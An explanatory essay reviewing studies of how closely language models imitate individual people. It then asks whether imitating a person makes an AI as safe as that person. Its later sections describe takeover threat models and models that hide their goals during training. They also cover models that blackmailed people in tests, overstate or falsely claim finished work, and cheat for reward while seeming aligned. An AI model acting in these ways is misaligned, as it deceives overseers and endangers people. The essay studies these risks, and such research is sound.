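An imitation can match a person in style, stated opinions, choices or reasoning, and matching one doesn't guarantee matching another. A model playing Curie might write letters that sound like hers but favour patents. It might oppose patents in conversation but take one out when real money is at stake. Or it might decline a patent only because her refusal is on record, and fail to apply her reasons to a case she never faced.

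The best tests use living people because, unlike Curie, they can answer the same new questions as their imitations. Most of these people are not famous, so the model must rely on the material in its input, whereas it has already learned a great deal about famous people.

### Writing style

*PERSONALBENCH* (Sawant, 2026) tested how closely the open model Qwen 3 32B could imitate the writing of 50 bloggers. The model received a neutral summary of a real post's content, usually with samples of the blogger's writing or a description of their style. A neural network trained to recognise authors then scored how similar the results were to the blogger's real posts. Real posts by the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.756, and real posts by different bloggers averaged 0.626. The imitations scored 0.508 at best, which is lower than the score for different bloggers and barely higher than the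 0.484 for text the model wrote with no information about the blogger.

The model did adapt to each blogger. When the network compared imitations only with one another, it rated two imitations of the same blogger as more similar than imitations of different bloggers about 92% of the time. But all the imitations kept the model's own style. Sawant didn't test fine-tuning, and larger models may do better.

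Another language model, acting as judge, gave a more favourable result. It listed five traits of each blogger's style and looked for them in new text. It found 54% of them in imitations based on a style description, but only 43% in the bloggers' own posts. Sawant's explanation is that a language model wrote both the style description and the judge's list after reading the same blog, so the imitations contained what the judge would look for. This is simpler than supposing that the imitations exaggerated the bloggers' habits.

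Friends can notice exaggeration too, but they often fail to spot an impostor. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Personal Imitation Game, in which someone chats with two anonymous players, a friend and an impostor, and decides which is the friend. In 30 rounds among people who knew one another, the questioner chose correctly 17 times, close to the 15 expected from guessing.

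The researchers built an AI imitation of the lead author, using an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, notes on his style and a short autobiography. When the AI played against a friend pretending to be him, questioners took the AI for the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it played against the author himself, they correctly picked the author in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI imitated him better than his friends could, or whether his friends could tell the AI from him.

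Some questioners complained that the AI overused emojis and repeated "Yo bruh". One called it incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't push back the way the author would have. The AI ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model, and was instructed to stay on topic, which may explain why it didn't push back. In the rounds without AI, questioners relied mostly on word choice, typing habits and signs of diligence or sociability. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, so an AI could win this game without sharing its target's values.

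### Why seeming authentic isn't enough

How good an imitation seems depends heavily on who judges it. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to build several imitations, all based on a small model. Judges ranked the imitations' replies alongside the volunteer's own. Five strangers, who had read only a basic profile, preferred one of the imitations to the real replies. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years ranked the real replies first more often than any imitation's.

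Fine-tuning on the messages worked better for casual chat, where style matters most, while looking up relevant old messages helped more with opinions. In one example, when asked about preferring big cities or small ones, the volunteer chose big cities, but the fine-tuned model replied that both had their appeal and asked, "What about you?"

Even experts on a person's work can mistake a model's answers for that person's. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and asked 425 participants to pick out Dennett's. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), the 25 experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Schwitzgebel and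 colleagues report that readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

This was a good result for a model far weaker than today's. But the test measured whether readers could recognise Dennett's answer, not whether he would have agreed with the model's. An answer can have his tone and favourite subjects and still defend a view he rejected.

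In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and had ChatGPT answer as the British public figures who had answered them on air. Half of these figures were politicians. A sample of 948 people in Britain rated ChatGPT's answers as more authentic than the real ones, by 0.66 standard deviations when they saw one answer at a time and by 0.22 when they saw both together.

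Participants rated real answers lower when the researchers attributed them to the wrong speaker, so they weren't believing everything they were shown. But when they compared the content of the real and invented answers, they judged about half of the pairs to be dissimilar and only about a third to be similar. Similarity in content had almost no relation to how authentic an answer seemed (a correlation of −0.16).

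The real speakers, who were answering live on television, said "I think" much more often than ChatGPT did, and their answers were less coherent and less relevant to the question. ChatGPT's answers were closer to what the public might expect a well-prepared politician to say. Someone who doesn't know the speaker can only compare an answer with the speaker's public image, which a model trained on the public record is good at reproducing. Raters may therefore give a caricature high marks for authenticity.

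### Opinions and choices

People can also rate imitations of themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), personas built from participants' own chats received an average rating of 4.83 on personalised questions, where 6 meant "very much like me". But people may readily recognise themselves in a flattering imitation, so a stricter test compares the imitation's answers with ones the person has already given.

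Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then answered survey questions, took a personality test and played games for money, and they repeated these tasks two weeks later. The researchers gave a model information about each person and instructed it to imitate that person.

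The 2024 version of the study drew wide interest because interview-based imitations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as those people matched their own earlier answers. The current version repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5. For the games, the table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

| Information given | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Error in games |
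|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Choosing the most common answer to every survey question would have matched 59.3% of answers, so demographic facts barely helped. The interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the model's accuracy with demographic facts alone and people's consistency with their own answers. The content of the interviews mattered more than their style, since the model still matched 68.7% when bullet-point summaries replaced them.

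People's choices in games, such as how much money to share with a stranger, were much harder to predict. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and no version of the imitation did clearly better. With survey answers included, the imitations tracked individual differences less well than with demographic facts alone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how these translate into behaviour.

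This makes it harder to know whether a model has a person's goals. A record of what someone said about money may be a poor guide to what they would do with it. Famous people's important choices are often on record too, which might help, but no comparable test seems to exist for them.

Digital twins did worse when researchers gave them unfamiliar tasks. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset with more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans. Twins based on it reached an average accuracy of 71.7% in early tests, about 88% of people's own consistency, as *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) recounts. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as

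accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale.

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The researchers also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome, which measures how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
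|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full data, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from more than 500 of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Their answers correlated somewhat better with the real people's answers, which can happen without any gain in accuracy. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Their twins are each off by one point whether they answer 3 and 3 or 3 and 5, but only the second pair of answers captures the difference between the two people.

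These twins used GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement, and the highest correlation they reached with any version was 0.232. The subject matter probably explains part of the contrast with the interview study. Its survey questions covered politics, religion and family, which people had talked about at length. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of those questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. An imitation of a famous person should likewise be most reliable on subjects the person wrote about and least reliable on new ones, where a user has the most reason to consult it.

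### The typical answer

Twins may do poorly because they give the answer typical of people with a similar profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, write a person's answer as the sum of two parts:

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + eᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the information the model receives about person i, such as country, age and personal values, f(xᵢ) is the typical answer for people with that profile, and eᵢ is how far person i's answer differs from the typical one. The researchers gave two models the profiles of 14,000 people from a survey of 28 European countries and compared the models' answers to 15 questions with each person's own.

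The profile accounted for only 19% of the variation in people's answers. It produced two to three times as much variation in the models' answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer but only 0.28 with the actual person's. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26.

The low correlations with individuals are partly due to the limits of the profiles, which explain only about 19% of the variation in people's answers. Even someone who knew the typical answer for every profile would reach a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19). The models couldn't have predicted the remaining variation, but they answered as if the profile determined far more than it does. Running them repeatedly didn't help, because their answers varied little between runs and that variation was unrelated to the person.

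A famous name gives a model much more information about a person than a profile does. But where the record has gaps, the model may fall back on what is typical of the person's group. Its imitation of Marie Curie would then have the views of an average physicist of her time, or of an average modern admirer.

### Reasoning

Researchers can study a person's reasoning by changing one circumstance and seeing whether the answer changes. Park and colleagues ran five published psychology experiments on both the participants and their imitations. The effects were typically about eight times as large in imitations given only demographic facts as in people, and about five times as large in imitations given interviews and survey answers. The imitations were much better at predicting which experiments would have larger effects than at predicting how large those effects would be.

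Sometimes an imitation may respond correctly only because the model has learned an experiment's result. For example, people tend to stick with a preselected option. In tests by Peng and colleagues, twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the well-known experiment was in the model's training data.

A famous person's recorded decisions are a weak test for the same reason. In a better test, researchers would give the model a new case, then remove whatever had mattered to the person and check whether the model's answer changed.

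### Stereotypes, sameness and the assistant underneath

In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the imitations' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, an imitation's answers were also closer to those of the generic model, meaning the same model with no personal information, than to those of the person it imitated. Park and colleagues also found that imitations based on demographic facts were closer to the generic model than to the person. But their imitations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the person on 73% of questions and with the generic model on 64%.

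Models also tend to stereotype the people they imitate, for example by giving a conservative more uniformly conservative views than the real person holds. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts, people's political ideology had an average correlation of 0.57 with their imitations' attitudes, compared with 0.26 with their own attitudes. Interviews and survey answers reduced the correlation for the imitations to 0.38.

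Many stereotypes come from outsiders. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, distinguish a model that answers as a member of a group would from one that answers as outsiders imagine members would. One of their test questions, which Democrats and Republicans answer differently, was whether Democrats would use violence to block Republican laws. Giving the model long, consistent life stories in interview form brought its answers up to 87% closer to those of real group members. This suggests that a ruler's diaries and letters would produce a better imitation than accounts by his enemies or admirers.

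An imitation can also reflect the assistant's own values. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins expressed more trust in other people than their humans did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and described targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly, whatever the person knew. In Park and colleagues' games, the imitations' choices were too close to those that would earn the most money, and richer material did nothing to correct this.

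Letting a model invent the details of a persona can make the imitation less faithful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, simulated American elections with personas based on census data, then had models add more and more detail. The simulated voters moved further left as the models wrote more. With the most detailed descriptions from Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. The same personas preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Park and colleagues, however, found almost no partisan lean in Claude Opus 5.5's imitations. Even so, giving the model Curie's own words is a better way to get a faithful imitation of her than having it write her biography first.

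### Forecasting without playing the part

A user who wants a person's judgement can ask for a forecast in the third person instead of role play. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the two give the same answers. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs, to four models. One prompt told the model to answer as if it came from a certain country, and another asked how someone from that country would answer. The researchers scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model to real people in that country:

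alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H).

B is the model's default answer in English, R is its answer with the prompt, H is the distribution of people's answers, and d is the distance between them, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Playing a person from the country | Forecasting a person from the country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

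Forecasting worked better than playing a part for three of the four models and equally well for Claude. The gains were modest. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's distance by about a fifth, from 0.343. Some of the distance was unavoidable, because a single answer can't match a population whose members disagree. Gemini gave usable answers to fewer questions when forecasting (79%) than when playing a part (86%), which makes its two scores harder to compare.

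The prompt wording may have put role play at a disadvantage. Every prompt ended by telling the model to choose the option that "best matches your view" if it was uncertain. A model playing an Egyptian could take this to mean its own view rather than the Egyptian's, although the same phrase should have affected the forecasts too.

All the models did best on religion, where countries differ greatly, and were weaker on trust in institutions. They also gained little for Britain, Canada and the United States, whose answers were already close to the models' defaults. If the same pattern holds for individuals, forecasting might capture how Curie differed from Napoleon but miss how she differed from another physicist in Paris. The study tested only countries, so it is uncertain whether forecasting would beat role play for a named person.

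A model predicting what Curie would say can also point out where she would be wrong, give a confidence level, and include disagreements among her biographers, whereas a model speaking as Curie would have to pick one version of her. But both rely on the same public record, so the prediction can contain the same legends and stereotypes as the performance.

If a model acts on its forecast of what a person would do, that person's aims still influence its conduct. An AI agent told to do whatever Napoleon would do could predict his next move in the third person and then carry it out.

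## Is a model that imitates a person as safe as that person?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even very advanced imitation learners, programs that learn to do what a human would do in the same situation, would probably not cause human extinction. For example, an agent that predicted what Napoleon would do and then did it could start a war. But it would be unlikely to end humanity, because Napoleon never controlled the whole world and never tried to kill everyone in it.

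### The argument from imitation

No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would let humanity die out. Cohen and Hutter add that an advanced imitation learner would probably imitate humans well. Taking over the world and letting everyone die would clearly distinguish it from a person, so its training works against such behaviour.

The argument depends on how close the imitation is. Let E be some harmful act, and let ε be the largest difference, over all possible acts, between how likely the model is to do something and how likely the person is to do it. Then

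P_model(E) ≤ P_person(E) + ε.

A model that imitates a person very closely would almost never do something that the person would almost never do. But a perfect imitation of a swindler would still swindle people. Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation is unlikely to lead to extinction, which does not rule out many smaller harms.

### Could something inside the imitator take over?

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, several of which involve part of the model pursuing its own ends. In 2008, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the model that makes these choices would aim to predict accurately, and it might seize the world's resources to do so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation, so the simplest picture it could form of its own effects would leave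 out the outside world.

Yudkowsky later argued that a model able to simulate a person making plans must contain an ability to plan, which could serve other goals. The reply is that planning differs from acting. A planning routine might work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but the plan has no effect unless something sends them.

In a 2019 paper, Evan Hubinger and others described a model that behaves well during training to keep its real goals from being changed, then pursues those goals after release. Cohen and Hutter answer that such an agent inside an imitation learner would do nothing during training except approve the output of the part that imitates humans. Something simpler could do that, they argue, so training should gradually replace the agent. They admit that this depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

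Another worry, raised by the AI researcher David Krueger, is that a model might learn to achieve X by any means instead of achieving X as a human would, because the first is a simpler idea. But the training data clearly distinguish the two, since no human in the data has taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task.

According to AI researcher Paul Christiano, a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere produced its training data and will insert well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that those beings could match our world's data only by luck, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world like ours. Christiano himself says only that his argument might be correct.

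### A character's destiny

The remaining objection comes from a short story by Gwern Branwen, and it doesn't require the model to have any goals of its own. In the story, a model infers from its recent output that it is in the origin story of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI in such stories usually seizes control and wipes out humanity, so the model expects that ending and acts it out.

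Cohen and Hutter doubt that a model would make this inference by default, because its training text was written by humans on Earth, and that explains the text better than a story about a superintelligence does. But someone could set up such a story deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it to destroy humanity.

Even then, they argue, the model would be imitating a human author who has no idea how to take over the real world. An author can simply write that the AI broke into every data centre on Earth, but a real break-in needs instructions that work. If someone wrote such a story in a document that sent the character's actions over the internet as real commands, the character still wouldn't take over the world.

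This answers the fear of takeover well, but it is less reassuring about smaller harms. An author who couldn't take over the world can still write a convincing blackmail letter. AI models have resorted to blackmail in tests, and Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks this behaviour comes from something close to the misaligned AIs in fiction.

The first reply is also weaker for today's chatbots than for a pure imitator of humans. Developers tell a chatbot, truthfully, that it is an AI, so text about AIs is relevant to predicting what it will say next. The second reply depends on the model adding no skill beyond the author's. A model that had learned hacking from practice could, in principle, supply working instructions where the author would have been vague.

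### Predicting a person can take more than being one

Cohen and Hutter assume that a model trained on human behaviour will resemble humans. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people is a different and harder task than being one of them. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to find its factors, which becomes extremely hard with large primes. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the writer's own ability.

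An imitator can also make a person's mistakes without being as error-prone as that person. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors he will make, and who makes them when she plays him.

In one reply to Yudkowsky's post, a critic argues that he shows only that the training task is prediction, whereas his title is a claim about what the trained model is. Another reply cites janus's definition of a simulator, which includes any model trained to predict, because running such a model repeatedly simulates whatever it predicts. Under that definition, a model could be both a predictor and a simulator.

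The chess model Maia-2 supports the comparison with the actress, because it kept nearly all its measured knowledge of the board when it imitated weak players. Some people are harmless only because they lack the ability to do harm. A model imitating an incompetent forger may still know how to forge well, in which case the forger's incompetence protects others only while the model stays in character.

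An actress also needn't share her character's aims. If she plays Marie Curie giving away a valuable process, that doesn't show whether she would give away her own fee. Similarly, a model might have aims apart from its characters', though this is disputed. If it does, it might drop a good character when playing that character conflicted with its own aims.

### The same person in a new situation

Even a model that shared Curie's aims would have to apply them in situations she never faced. Researchers call it distribution shift when a model has to act in situations unlike those it learned from. Curie worked at human speed, among colleagues who could object, and with a reputation to lose. A foundation might run 1,000 copies of a faithful imitation of her to award research grants, but no record shows how she would act if she were copied a thousand times, decided in seconds, or could escape any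 punishment.

Running many copies of a model that imitates a person can cause harm even if each copy behaves as that person would. A scientist who favours radium research is only one member of a committee, but 1,000 copies with the same preference could direct a whole field's money towards that research.

Rare errors become common when a model acts quickly. Suppose each copy takes 10,000 actions a day and acts out of character once in a million actions. The 1,000 copies together would act out of character about ten times a day. A person with the same error rate who made 100 decisions a day would do so about once every 27 years.

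Escaping punishment raises a problem that a closer imitation can't solve. Let H be the hypothesis that Curie was honest in all circumstances, and H′ the hypothesis that she was honest only when others would probably have discovered a lie. If the record D covers only situations where they would have, both hypotheses predict it equally well. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | D) / P(H′ | D) = P(H) / P(H′).

The record doesn't change the odds of how Curie would behave in this situation, however many letters it contains, so the model has to fall back on what it has learned about people in general, or about AIs. Even Curie might not have known how she would behave, so it is unclear what being "as safe as Curie" would mean here.

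The simulated person might also notice that their situation is unusual. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the 2023 paper by Hubinger and others, describes running a company by simulating interviews with Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realize that someone was using his answers to run a company and conclude that he was in a simulation. According to the paper, it would be hard to predict what he would do next.

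### When the best author is an AI

The central rule in *Conditioning Predictive Models* for getting AI alignment research out of a predictor is to have it predict humans and never other AIs, whose aims might be dangerous. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

The choice of author affects how hard the model tries. When Hubinger and his co-authors gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the title as that of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote as if it had one. This shows only that the model predicted such a report would claim a solution, and is little evidence of whether the solution was good.

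Asking a model for better work can change whose work it predicts. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, as AIs improve, a model asked for sufficiently strong research may predict what an AI would write instead of what a person would.

A model's prediction about who wrote a paper can change quickly. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the author is an AI.

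| Quality requested | Humans who could write it | AIs that could write it | Probability of an AI author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Extraordinary | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 91% |

If the model predicts that a text's author is an AI, it may predict one that tries to manipulate its readers. Even a model far less capable than a superintelligence could do damage by writing what it predicts such an AI would write.

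Attributing a text to a real person should make it more likely that a human wrote it, but only if that person could have done the work. A paper on quarks dated 1905 and attributed to Curie would more plausibly be a modern forgery, fiction or the work of an AI.

The paper suggests several ways to keep the predicted author human:

- **Make powerful AI unlikely in the imagined world.** A prompt could describe a collapse in AI investment, or even a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. But the model may give some probability to a hostile superintelligence that already exists and can fake any evidence. If the described events are less likely than that, the model should predict the hostile AI.
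- **Predict the past.** Training only on older text reduces the chance of an AI author, but sacrifices useful data.
- **Divide the work.** Each request could be small enough for a human to complete in a short time. If each has an independent probability p of producing a deceptive AI's work, one such result should appear in about 1/p requests.
- **Remove AI-written text from training.** The model might then learn that its texts always have human authors. However, a hostile AI could still persuade humans to write what it wanted.
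- **Ask for less.** Users could make a series of increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve. Going further would add risk without adding ability.

Even if these measures work, they have a limit, which the paper puts at roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve in ideal conditions over about five years. Its writers hope this would be enough to help align stronger systems, for which their method would no longer work.

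### What has changed since 2023

In early 2023, pretraining used the vast majority of the computing needed to train a large language model, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* guessed that later training mostly drew out abilities the model already had. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. A model scored on solving a mathematics problem doesn't have to solve it the way a person would.

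Hubinger's later estimates, which are his own judgements rather than measurements, reflect this change. At the start of 2024, he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from scaling up pretraining alone at 5–10%. By November 2025 he had lowered it to 1–5%, because predictive models had stayed predictors as they grew. In 2024 he put the risk at 10–15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a harmful persona, and at 20–25% for extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. In 2025 he still considered reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks the most worrying. For example, an AI trained by running a business for profit may learn to gather resources and influence because doing so earns more money.

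He also thinks the persona that scores best could change as models become more capable. A weak model that imitates an imagined superintelligence will do it badly and score poorly. A stronger model may score better with this imitation than by playing a less capable AI from fiction. If the imagined superintelligence is hostile, it may also be much better at hiding its hostility.

According to a more optimistic reply to Hubinger's essay, today's AI looks more like "multitudes of humans" than like the ruthless optimisation many pessimists expected. The reply predicts that training on long tasks will make models more single-minded, but probably not enough to overcome their human-like starting point and the other safeguards.

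Developers have also moved away from the rule against predicting AIs, since modern assistants openly speak as AIs. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of good AI characters to the training data, which would give the Assistant better characters to draw on. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A case for model persona research* argues that studying personas is an especially practical way to influence how models behave in unfamiliar situations.

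### Would a good persona survive superintelligence?

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, writes that AIs that learn by imitating people aren't ruthless by default, because most people aren't. But he thinks imitation alone can't produce superintelligence, which would take a system that searches for whatever actions bring about a desired future. Such a search can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

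Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new science, they would have to keep some ideas and discard others based on the results. He argues that this selection would shape them more with each century, and the original human text less.

A reader replied that humans invented writing and industry by pursuing goals, while their social instincts kept most of them from becoming ruthless, and that a good enough imitation might inherit both. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they are after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not how they change during that month. If he is right, a model could match a person at every recorded stage of life and still develop differently after the last one.

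He also holds that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. The same reader objected that a growing share comes from reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra has since corrected errors in specialists' unpublished physics solutions, which makes it harder to treat a model's abilities as copied from individual experts, though it doesn't show which stage of training produced this ability.

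*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* explains how further training could weaken a persona that works well today. A persona can affect which options a model comes up with and which one it chooses. Suppose a robot is making coffee and a baby is in its way. A kind persona wouldn't suggest kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. Heavy training on mathematics and programming could change both steps in ways that experience wouldn't change a person. The pretraining data also contain nothing written by a real superintelligence, so they can't show what a kind one would do.

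One reply to the post is that people who greatly increased their own intelligence wouldn't have an example to follow either. This doesn't solve the problem, but it suggests that the problem isn't specific to personas. Another reply is that motives strengthened in training will mostly persist, so the danger is a persona that always resented its work and shows that resentment only once it has power.

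The most practical reply is that developers could settle for building human-level AI safety researchers, a kind of character that the training data do contain, and have them work on the harder problem. This is close to the original plan in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Hubinger supports this use of AI researchers but warns that making them trustworthy may itself require solving some of the hard problems.

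### Which premises hold today?

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion about imitation learners to systems trained to be as competent as possible at long-term planning, which they consider a serious danger. A base model trained mostly on human writing comes close to the imitation learner they describe. Developers also train today's leading assistants to be helpful and to succeed at tasks, so those assistants don't fit the description closely. Public information doesn't show how much of their behaviour still comes from imitation. Knowing the share of computing spent on imitation wouldn't settle the question, because a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour considerably.

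The argument also assumes close imitation, which is doubtful, at least for individuals. Models given long interviews with people still predicted those people's choices in games for money no better than the average choice did. This error matters less for the risk of extinction, since avoiding it requires only that the model resemble people in general, than for someone who wants Curie's particular honesty or restraint. An agent with tools also acts in situations that her record doesn't cover.

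Some current misbehaviour looks more like a result of how models are scored than of imitating people. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. Humans do these things too, so the behaviour alone doesn't show whether scoring or imitation caused it.

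*RL creates split personas* describes a model that cheated for reward after reinforcement learning but appeared aligned when nothing suggested it was being graded or rewarded. The model also didn't seem aware of its tendency to cheat. A model playing Curie could therefore give honest answers in conversation and still fake a result when a test rewarded doing so.

More capable systems may be harder to check. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Given the physics results, that may no longer be true in every field, but people can still inspect much of what models do.

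Researchers could measure how much of a person's character a model keeps after reinforcement learning. They would train several versions of one base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and give each version the same material about Curie. Each would then run experiments in which a false result scored higher than an honest failure. If the versions with more training faked more results while still sounding like Curie, sounding like her would be poor evidence that a model was as safe as she was.

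## What is different when the person imitated is powerful?

A poor imitation of Curie, who ran a laboratory, might waste a research budget. Heads of state and chief executives command armies, police forces or tens of thousands of employees, and copies of them are more worrying for three reasons. People who win power may have been unusually ambitious to begin with, and holding power may have changed them since. A copy may also act for the original, so that people obey it as they would the person.

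A powerful person's character includes their ambition and the ways holding office has changed them, and these traits could affect a copy in any job. The copy's authority depends on the job it is given, so even a copy of a modest and honest executive could have too much authority.

### Do powerful people have different characters?

In *Cheating at the Top* (2021), Kim and Guinote ran five studies with 1,366 people to find out whether power makes people dishonest or whether dishonest people tend to gain power. They focused on dominance, a tendency to be forceful and assertive to get one's way.

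In one study, 179 employed adults threw a virtual die five times and reported the total. They believed that a total of 14 or more would qualify them for well-paid extra work, but the researchers had fixed the throws to add up to 12. About 35% lied. Managers scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on dominance than other employees. This is a small difference, since a randomly chosen manager would be more dominant than a randomly chosen other employee about 59% of the time.

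Managers were also more likely to lie, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Kim and Guinote controlled for dominance. They suggest that powerful people may seem dishonest because dominant people seek power, rather than because power corrupts. The evidence for this is weak, because controlling for dominance reduced the estimated effect of power only from 0.36 to 0.30, and the study was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

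Two of the other studies tested the effects of power more directly, by randomly assigning people to powerful or powerless roles, but the results were inconsistent. Research that Kim and Guinote review suggests that the effect depends on the person and the situation. For example, people act more selfishly when they see power as an opportunity than when they see it as a responsibility.

Findings on the desire for power are mixed too. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* cites earlier work that linked this desire to risky gambling, autocratic business decisions and keeping more money for oneself. But in its own experiment, arousing the desire could make people more generous, depending on whether others were present. Promotion may also change people in ways unrelated to honesty. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* found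 that openness predicted moves into managerial and professional jobs and also changed after them.

Most of these people were students or ordinary employees, so the results may not apply well to presidents. Small differences in who gets promoted could add up over a career. Suppose that 20% of people are highly dominant, and that they are 20% more likely than others to win each promotion. After eight promotions, they would make up about 52% of the people remaining. These numbers are invented, but a study of the British civil service that Kim and Guinote cite found that managers were more dominant than the public, and senior managers more so.

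Power may attract ambitious people or change those who hold it, and the difference matters to anyone building a copy. If it attracts them, a copy made from a president's student letters would already be ambitious. If it changes them, a copy made from those letters would be safer than one made from speeches the president gave in office. Even then, a model told that it held office might imitate the changes it had learned to expect in people who gain power.

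### What doubles of powerful people do

Most reported AI doubles of executives only talk. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin issuer Circle, used Claude to build an agent that would think and write like him, and supplied it with his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. According to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), he first used this "Jeremy Allaire skill" to draft text, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees.

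Employees can discuss an idea with the skill before they bring it to Allaire, who still makes the decision. But an employee might drop a proposal because the skill criticised it, in which case the skill would in effect have rejected it without Allaire ever hearing of it.

Other doubles help staff prepare for a meeting or give them feedback. HCAMag's *Uber staff are using an AI clone of their CEO* reports that some teams at Uber built a "Dara AI" to rehearse presentations before giving them to the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who learned about it from a member of his team. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (April 2026) described a more ambitious project at an early stage. Meta was training a photorealistic Zuckerberg on his mannerisms, public statements and recent thinking about strategy so that it could talk with employees and give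 them feedback. A separate "CEO agent" was meant to help Zuckerberg himself, for example by finding information quickly.

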